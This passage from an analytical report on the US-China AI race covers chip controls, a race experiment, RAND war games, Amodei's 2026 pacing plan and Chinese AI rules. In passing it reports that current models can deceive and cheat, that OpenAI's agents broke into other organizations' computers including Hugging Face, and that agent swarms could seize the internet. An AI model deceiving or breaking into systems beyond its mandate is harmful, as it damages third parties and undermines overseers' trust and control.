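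Ding's stronger objection is about the speed of adoption. Anthropic expects a government to field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten technologies used across the whole economy and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States if their models were equal, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

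Even AI companies have had to reorganize around their own tools. Ding describes three engineers at OpenAI who built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. A larger organization would have much more to change. This history is good evidence about how people and institutions adapt, but weaker evidence about a technology that can do some of the adapting itself. One reader replied that Ding had almost ignored the possibility of AI improving AI.

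If Ding is right about adoption, a year's lead in 2028 is worth much less, and so is an alignment method that adds a few weeks to it. Mowshowitz's version of the advocates' argument would then matter more, because the slow part of adoption would be persuading organizations to trust AI systems with real work.

Ding also questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer. He cites the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, but the passage he quotes is about adding more teams. In the basic version of that model, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. His other point is harder to answer: tighter chip controls make China less willing to cooperate on safety, and an agreement that relied on verification built into chips would need Chinese consent.

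### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Nvidia and other critics argue that controls push China to build its own chip industry, which will eventually leave the United States with neither the sales nor the leverage. Ding partly shares this concern and adds that other countries may rearrange their supply chains so that future controls can't reach them. The critics' best example is LongCat 2.0, an AI model that the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan released in June 2026. Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul, and within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

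LongCat shows that a Chinese company can train a competitive model without Nvidia chips, but the Huawei figures suggest that China can't yet make enough chips for all its developers and their customers. Chinese factories lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. They also struggle to mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need.

It is also unclear whether selling chips to China would slow its efforts to make its own. Beijing had been funding a domestic chip industry for years before the controls began. Alexander argues that China would use American chips while developing its own, and the cloud executive whom Anthropic quotes also dismissed the idea that imports would hold back self-sufficiency. China reportedly refused the H200s to protect its own industry, which suggests that self-sufficiency is already its priority.

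Some critics argue that a very large American lead could frighten Beijing into giving chips an even higher priority. Alexander replies that anyone who wants to keep the lead small for this reason can't also object to safety rules on the grounds that they might shrink it.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different decades in mind. Alexander expects China to overcome its chip shortage in the 2030s, with or without controls. If the most important AI advances come before then, controls extend the American lead when it is most valuable, which is worth a somewhat earlier Chinese chip industry. If AI changes national power as slowly as electricity did, that lead could end before it matters, and China would still have its chip industry sooner.

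## How people behave in race experiments and war games

Formal models of AI races assume that competitors calculate carefully. Researchers have also put people into simplified races, as paid volunteers at a computer or as players in war games. These studies give some evidence on how competitors respond to each other and whether being ahead makes them more careful, but none on whether alignment research raises capability.

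### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report the most detailed experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them in anonymous pairs. Each player ran a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player with more steps won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

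Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 units more in each round, or about 3 pence, whatever the rival chose. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the rival earned 0.6. But the winner, or both players after a tie, risked losing all earnings from the race. The risk for someone who chose Unsafe every time was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game, and half that for someone who chose it half the time.

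The table applies these rules to a race of nine rounds and gives the first player's expected earnings in units.

| First player against second player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Unsafe once, then Safe, against always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |

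In the two riskier versions, a pair does far better if both players always choose Safe than if both always choose Unsafe. But each player has a strong temptation to choose Unsafe once against a cautious rival, because one such move is enough to win by half a step and raises the player's expected earnings by more than two thirds even when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

### The predictions that failed

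Fernández Domingos and Han recorded their main hypotheses before collecting data (preregistration), so that they couldn't choose hypotheses to fit the results. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither hypothesis.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent version and 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent version. These rates were nearly the same even though a winner who played at them had about a one in three chance of losing everything in the first version and a one in two chance in the second. Each player had also picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70, as a measure of their attitude to risk. People who picked riskier gambles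 were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

This counts against theories that assume people calculate carefully, including the one in the same paper. That theory compares four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. It predicts that Unsafe play will almost vanish at a maximum risk of 90 percent if people reliably switch to whichever strategy pays best. To match what people did, Fernández Domingos and Han had to assume that people respond only weakly to payoffs. At the response strength that fits best, someone would switch to a strategy that pays 50 units more only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they chose at random.

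The theory did have one tentative success. After seeing the first results, the researchers revised it, and the new version predicted clearer differences at lower levels of risk. They then added the 10 percent version, in which people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, about eight percentage points more than in the other versions. The difference was statistically significant in simple comparisons, but not in regressions that adjusted for characteristics such as age and nationality and allowed for players influencing their partners. The volunteers also differed because the researchers ran the versions on different dates. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version but only 23 percent in the 60 percent version. Even the effect of a low risk is therefore uncertain.

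### Copying a rival and catching up

The paper's positive findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing how people had played. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The firmer finding is that players copied their rivals. In the simpler regressions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. In the fuller regressions, which let the effect vary with the state of the race, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by about 1.8 for a player who had just chosen Safe. That would turn a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe into 65 percent. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the figure is only 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying probably comes from pairs that settled into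 Unsafe play and stayed there. Still, copying is easy to believe because people do it in many experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, another game in which each player is tempted to exploit the other.

The finding in the paper's title, that players who fell behind took more risks, is much less certain. In the fullest regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter with each step of lead when both players had just chosen Safe. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (*p* = 0.113) if the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round. In a simpler regression the sign reverses, and leaders appear slightly more likely than followers to choose Unsafe. One likely reason is that players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in the lead. This makes it hard to separate the effect of leading from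 a player's existing tendency to take risks.

The effect of a lead also depends on the previous round. If we add up the coefficients in the fullest regression, each step of lead is associated with about 23 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe after a round in which both players chose Unsafe. That sum could easily be noise, but it doesn't fit the idea that leaders relax while followers grow desperate. The paper's title says that falling behind "drives" unsafe development, but the paper warns that its regressions do not establish causes.

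The rules could also explain any extra risk-taking by those behind. Since only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, a player with no hope of catching up gained 1.4 units from every Unsafe move and risked nothing. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, a player could even earn more by losing than by tying. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, staying half a step behind for nine rounds would earn 16.6 units, compared with an expected 6.8 for drawing level. A country that is behind in AI has no such protection, because its own systems or the leader's could still cause a disaster.

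### War games about AI

War games have much less of this control, but their decisions are more realistic and their players are often more relevant. One of the longest-running is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game with cards and dice that academics have been developing since 2019. Players represent governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project supports fears that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

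The game's designers wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks as well as explore possible futures, and they put the players in race-like conditions from the start. The game can therefore help people see how a race might go wrong, but not how likely governments are to start one. Any such game also needs rules for how much time or other resources safety work takes and what happens to players who skip it. If the rules make safety work slow, players who neglect it will pull ahead, and the result will reflect the designers' view of the alignment tax.

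RAND has run the largest recent series of exercises on American policy. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president, and recommend a response to a crisis involving AGI. According to Girven, who works on the project, RAND ran 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average session has about 13 players. Some players have relevant experience. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 119 participants in ten sessions on an AI-designed virus included senior government officials.

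The scenario closest to the race with China is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Players first receive intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). A leading American AI company then says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. Players often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or classified data.

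The players disagreed mainly because they held different beliefs about AGI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

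These results are less informative than they sound, since we would expect the people who fear China most to want to counter it. Predd and colleagues also don't report in their main findings how many players took each view. No comparison group faced a slower or more cautious China, so we can't tell from the sessions how much the news of a Chinese program changed anyone's recommendation. But the players' disagreement suggests that being in a race doesn't determine what officials will do. The same findings include safety as a reason to sacrifice some advantage, and they don't mention anyone proposing alignment research as a way to get ahead.

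Another scenario suggests how an alignment failure could make a race more dangerous. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four sessions about a robot insurgency in which players recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. If officials mistook an accident for a Chinese attack, they might retaliate when they needed China's help.

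A few exercises have involved elected politicians. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes one that the center held in July 2026 for members of two House committees. It dealt with AI-enabled cyber threats, so it provides no direct evidence about how legislators would trade safety against speed.

### What carries over to governments

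The copying result applies best to choices that a rival can see. Players in the online experiment learned after every round what their rival had chosen and how much risk the rival had built up. A government can see that another country has repealed a safety rule or released a powerful model, but it usually can't see how many weeks a developer spent on testing. It then has to respond to a guess, and if it is nervous, it may guess that its rival is being reckless.

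If governments do copy each other, the United States would lose less of its lead by being cautious than people fear, but investing in alignment research would also widen that lead less than Rosenblatt and Berg promise.

We can infer very little about governments from the size of the effects in the experiment. Participants decided alone for twenty minutes, with a £2 prize, and had no advisers to correct them and no future relationship with their rival to protect. They couldn't negotiate, inspect each other's work or sign an agreement. RAND's exercises have a committee and experienced players, but everyone is on the American side and the scenario fixes what China does. Neither kind of study includes both a government that has to debate its decisions and a rival that reacts to them, so we can't use either to predict how Beijing would respond to an American alignment program.

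### Testing a race in which safety pays

In every version of the online experiment, Safe was the slower choice, so the experiment can't show what people would do if alignment research made them faster. According to Teesside University, Han's employer, the project behind the experiment includes plans to study penalties for unsafe behavior, rewards for safe behavior, and safety agreements. A cash reward would make Safe more profitable but wouldn't move a player ahead in the race, so it wouldn't test the advocates' claim either.

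A suitable test would change only the number of steps. Suppose Safe now moves a player 1.75 steps and Unsafe still moves them 1.5. In one treatment, the player who chooses Safe keeps the whole benefit. In another, each Safe move also advances the rival by half a step, to represent what the rival learns from published research.

| Treatment | Steps from choosing Safe | Extra steps for the rival | Lead gained from Safe | Lead gained from Unsafe |
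|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Safety pays, no leakage | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Safety pays, with leakage | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

The lead figures don't include the rival's own move. In the second row, people who want to win should nearly always choose Safe. In the third, Safe is still the faster choice, but it gives a lead a quarter of a step smaller than Unsafe does. If people then played about as unsafely as in the original experiment, that would suggest that leakage can cancel the incentive to invest in safety even when safety makes the investor faster. If most chose Safe anyway, competitors may care more about their own progress than the formal models assume.

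The researchers should randomly assign people to treatments on the same days and preregister their predictions about copying and catching up. In half the pairs, they could also make a setback wipe out both players' earnings, which would show whether followers take more risks only because losing protects them from setbacks. Based on the variation in play in the original experiment, about 90 people per treatment would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference in Unsafe play if everyone acted independently. Because partners influence each other, the researchers might need up to twice as many.

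Even in this design, players know that safety helps them, which real officials don't know. In another treatment, the computer could secretly decide at the start whether Safe moves players 1.25 or 1.75 steps on average, and vary each move randomly so that players couldn't tell which from a single try. If Safe was faster, players who fell behind early might never choose it often enough to find out. Rosenblatt and Berg think AI companies neglect useful alignment research, and this treatment would test whether competition alone could produce that mistake.

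## What the United States has done under pressure to race

Governments rarely explain their incentives, but we can infer some from their actions. In 2026 the American government repeatedly said the country had to beat China, but it also took an American company's best models off the market for nearly three weeks. The companies were also inconsistent, as their leaders called for a slowdown in September and released stronger models in November.

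### China as an argument in Washington

In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's 2026 investigation *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces such appeals back to 2017, when China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

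Companies have cited competition with China to ask for different things. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI made the same argument for military spending. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's 2025 AI plan, and gave competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data.

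People who believe the United States is in an AI race with China disagree about whether to sell China advanced chips. Officials under President Biden thought the race was a reason to stop. Chhabra (2025), who had moved from the Biden White House to Anthropic, told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, think the race is a reason to sell China the chips, because they want the rest of the world to depend on American technology.

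Transformer acknowledges that some of the advocates are sincere, and discloses that its main funder has close links to Anthropic, one of the companies it discusses. Its evidence of opportunism is strongest for requests that have little to do with China, such as those on copyright. But a self-interested claim can still be true. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official concluded that this was a sales pitch. By 2026, however, Chinese developers were only about six months behind American ones.

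Conduct that costs a company money is better evidence of sincerity than an advertisement. Chhabra pointed out that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based, and said no other frontier developer had done this. Anthropic lost sales, although the policy also made it harder for Chinese competitors to copy its models.

None of the campaigns that Transformer describes used China to win money for alignment research. Rosenblatt and Berg are using the same kind of argument for alignment that had already worked for chips, weapons and deregulation. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, alignment researchers would have a good reason to talk about China even if their work had no effect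 on the race.

### The June withdrawal

In June 2026, Washington held back American AI companies while a Chinese competitor was close behind, which people who expect safety to lose out often assume it would never do. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, counts this episode as the second in a series of ever larger brakes on the industry, after the OpenAI board's brief firing of Altman in 2023. A June 2026 executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

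That month Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared American political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Commerce Department was able to act in three days because it relied on powers it already had.

The assumption therefore does not always hold. But the episode is weaker evidence that the government will generally trade speed for safety. Export controls exist to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so fear of China may have been a reason for the delay instead of an obstacle to it. Politics may also have played a part. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", although hostility to Anthropic can't explain the request to OpenAI. The government did not order either company to stop training, so the episode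 shows at most that it will accept a short delay in public access to a particular model that alarms it.

OpenAI also slowed down without an order, though not for long. In August it said it would slow the development of Astra, then its newest model, because of cybersecurity concerns. By mid-November it had released both GPT-6 Astra and a successor.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 people at frontier companies, said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at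 both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) begins its account of that month's public argument with his resignation.

Four days later, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

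He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because companies can't legally coordinate on everything.
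3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Training would continue throughout. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks this would have been pointless in 2023, because studying alignment in the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers now have something to study. Amodei accepts that safety research once needed better models more than it needed time, which partly answers the objection that it still does.

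Amodei's plan is to slow capability down so that alignment can keep up, so he evidently doesn't expect competition to produce enough alignment research. If such research reliably improved models faster than other work did, a company could pull ahead by doing more of it, and nobody would need to negotiate a slowdown. He could still believe that some alignment work improves models enough to justify its cost.

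### How much time the lead can buy

Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But he also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). That lead is about six months.

The two positions are compatible if slower American progress also slows China, which would have less to copy. Suppose each month of American delay holds Chinese developers back by *h* months. A delay of *d* months then costs the United States *d*(1 − *h*) months of its lead, so a lead of *L* months runs out when the delay reaches

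*L* ÷ (1 − *h*).

With a six-month lead, American companies could delay by six months if China copied nothing, by 12 months if *h* were a half, and by 24 months if *h* were three quarters. Gan's model implies that *h* is about a half, because in it a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A 12-month delay would just reach the lower end of what Amodei wants, and it would use up the whole lead.

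The other way to gain time is to start with a longer lead, which is why a plan for slowing down contains so much about chips. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Anthropic thinks such measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which matches the year or two that Amodei wants for safety. His plan would therefore use up the lead to make time for safety. A country that extended its lead through alignment research could use the extra months in the same way, but it would then no longer be further ahead.

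Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but doubts that a lead in models means much by itself, because a better model does not produce drones without factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers. He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming it will obey the Chinese state. Amodei mostly answers this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where he writes that Chinese projects would run the risk of misalignment, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily.

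Bauschard's objection about Beijing's response is harder to dismiss. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were close to AGI. The earlier formula for the lead measures China's response as *r*, the number of months by which it closes the gap, and the damage from a war over Taiwan can't be measured in months.

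### Who agreed, and who gains

By the evening of September 12, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes Altman's post, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk's "Dario is right". Altman said OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay appeared. Parekh, who sides with Huang, says Washington declined the proposal. Trump published many posts that week about winning, which Leavy (2026) applauded in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

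Other critics thought Amodei was protecting his company. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks that every proposal in the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company will revise any that get in its way.

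A common speed limit tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, and Amodei promised that pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". But if the plan only locked in Anthropic's position, we would expect the companies behind Anthropic to refuse, and OpenAI and xAI agreed. Their agreement is only modest evidence that the plan does more than that, because they gave up nothing by agreeing at the time, and Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers. Still, the companies may gain more from a lower risk of disaster than they lose from keeping their present rank.

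In November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how he thinks safety practices spread between competitors. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in it. If so, safety investment can improve a company's capability by attracting good researchers, regardless of its direct effect on the models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this approach but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem like a good fit. Anthropic's recruits would probably have worked for another American company otherwise, so hiring them would help the US lead over China less than it helps Anthropic.

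Amodei also wants other companies to adopt Anthropic's published safety methods. Such spillover is a drawback for Rosenblatt and Berg's argument, because it gives others the gain, but it is what Amodei intends. He says his "Race to the Top" does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He admits, though, that a company can influence others more when it leads, and that leading accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the benefit does not justify the acceleration, because competitors copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions, and he considers the precautions badly inadequate.

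### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards.

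The agreement is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment but no fine. It does not limit how fast companies may develop AI, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged. It does mention possible future "laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for companies "accepting responsibility".

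The government chose the first of Amodei's three steps, audits, and left out the second, a speed limit. This fits the incentives fairly well, since audits burden a company little and don't obviously help China, while a speed limit could shrink the United States' lead. Trump also promised that day not to "stifle" the technology. Huang, who had opposed a slowdown, signed as well and said, "Safety is how trust is earned." His statement is close to the argument that better alignment helps by increasing adoption, which a company that sells chips has good reason to want.

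Two other stories from the same day showed the pressures on OpenAI. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its agents started breaking into other organizations' computers. Altman said the company would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, it was also reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The postponement suggests Altman thought public shareholders would make caution harder, though private investors also expect growth.

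### Whether the companies slowed down

The companies carried out the inspection part of the plan. In October, Anthropic gave six members of METR, the testing group, access similar to its employees'. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November.

The signatories' releases show no sign of a slowdown. Meta introduced its most capable models on October 12, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Three of the six signatories released their strongest public models within about seven weeks of signing. The companies had presumably done much of the work on these models before September, so the dates are better evidence of their willingness to delay a release than of the speed of research afterwards.

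In an assessment published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Progress sped up even though Anthropic had argued more prominently than any other company for a slower pace. This doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored its own proposal, since it might have been moving faster still without the proposal.

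The assessment is also a first test of whether embedded evaluators can be independent. Karpf had predicted that they would either go to work for the industry or be hopelessly outmatched. Bank supervisors, he noted, have influence because the law puts them in the banks. METR did publish findings unfavorable to Anthropic, and it said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Karpf was therefore wrong, at least in this case, to expect mere deference, but he was right that a company keeps a great deal of power over an evaluator it has invited in.

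Those redactions show a conflict between outside oversight and keeping a lead. The public needs to know how AI is speeding up AI research to judge the danger, but competitors could use the same information to speed up their own research. Letting a regulator read the evidence in confidence would avoid some of this conflict, though Anthropic's arrangement with METR does not give the government that role.

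### The bills in Congress

By early December members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Where it could cost American companies time |
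|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | When the government blocks a model |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release | At every release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions, possible limits on the growth of capability | During training as well as at release |

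The last column is an inference from the powers each proposal would create. An American regulator can't stop Moonshot from training its next model, so each of these powers could shrink the lead if China did nothing in return. The risk is smallest under the FRONTIER Act. Under the MONITOR Act, the risk depends on how long approval takes, though a developer could work on its next model while it waits. Only the SAFE AI Act could directly limit the progress that determines the lead inside the laboratories.

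Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect only 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it immediately, they would begin around the middle of 2028, well after the six to 12 months in which Amodei thinks a swarm of agents could become able to seize the internet.

Amodei proposed an outline for legislation in November. It includes risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace frontier development. He answers the objection that China would benefit by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz reports that he therefore supports three further bills, MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security. Separating the safety rules from the measures against China makes sense, because Congress has no power to pass a law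 that restrains developers in both countries. But it also means that Congress could pass one half without the other. If it passed only the safety rules, American companies would slow down without the longer lead that is supposed to give them time to do so.

The White House has used the race to argue for fewer rules. In March it published a four-page framework for national legislation that would override state AI laws, as part of its aim to "win the AI race", according to Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026). None of the three proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws, and Amodei also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas.

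### What alignment research receives

Public statements give only a rough idea of how much American companies and agencies spend on alignment research. The Pentagon's $1.8 billion request was for AI of every kind. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them. Those efforts include much more than alignment research, and the fraction can't be converted into a dollar amount. In Gan's model, racing laboratories put 5 percent of their compute into safety, but that figure is an assumption.

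Any total for alignment spending would also depend on what counts as alignment research. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on research and training, including $1 billion on teaching models to follow instructions and another $100 million on looking for hidden goals and deception. Alignment's share is 11 percent if both kinds of work count and 1 percent if only the second does. A company that wanted to look responsible would report the higher figure, while advocates of more public funding would cite the lower one.

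In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that companies are "massively underinvesting" in alignment and safety, even for their own interests. He thinks they could become safer without giving up anything else they want. If he is right, the pressure to race has made companies worse at pursuing their own advantage, much as Rosenblatt and Berg claim. Alternatively, companies may be right that the next dollar spent on alignment would bring them less than a dollar spent on capability. What companies did in 2026 fits both explanations. Companies that can double the pace of their research are clearly good at finding what improves models, which counts somewhat against the idea that they have overlooked a large and easy gain. But they also ignored warnings that, if heeded, would have spared OpenAI a damaging incident.

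The evaluators now working inside these companies could help settle the matter by recording how much compute and how many researchers each kind of alignment work receives, and whether the resulting models reach customers sooner. Published totals would reveal far less to Chinese developers than the research methods that Anthropic redacted.

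## What China has done, and the talks between the two governments

Rosenblatt and Berg cite China as evidence for their argument, saying that Beijing already understands that alignment research makes AI more capable. Chinese officials do often talk about keeping AI under control, but their published policies mostly justify this by political order, independence from foreign technology and public trust, not by the prospect of better models.

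### What "controllable" covers

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Officials were to develop AI vigorously while taking the risks seriously, so that development would stay "safe, reliable and controllable." The passage describes safety as a condition on growth rather than a source of it.

Xi Jinping repeated the phrase in April 2025, when he told the Politburo that China needed systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. But "controllable" can mean several things. In the same speech he called for "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software, meaning products that China can make without foreign suppliers, and alignment research does not help achieve that.

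China also controls what models say about politics. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A technical standard from February 2024 set out tests for compliance with these rules. It lists 31 risks, eight of which concern core socialist values. A developer must put at least 1,000 test questions to its model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of them. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a model that avoids those subjects will fail. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

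To pass the tests, a developer has to train its model to say what the authorities want, which it can do with much the same methods that make a chatbot helpful. Chinese companies therefore get plenty of practice at controlling how models behave. Some of that skill probably transfers to other kinds of alignment, but the tests don't reward better reasoning.

Chinese regulators have also acted as if safety rules slow AI development. The April 2023 draft of the chatbot rules required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted systems that the public could not use. The State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. These decisions show the government weighing safety against speed, as governments usually do, but they concerned regulation rather than research,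 so they don't show what officials think of alignment methods.

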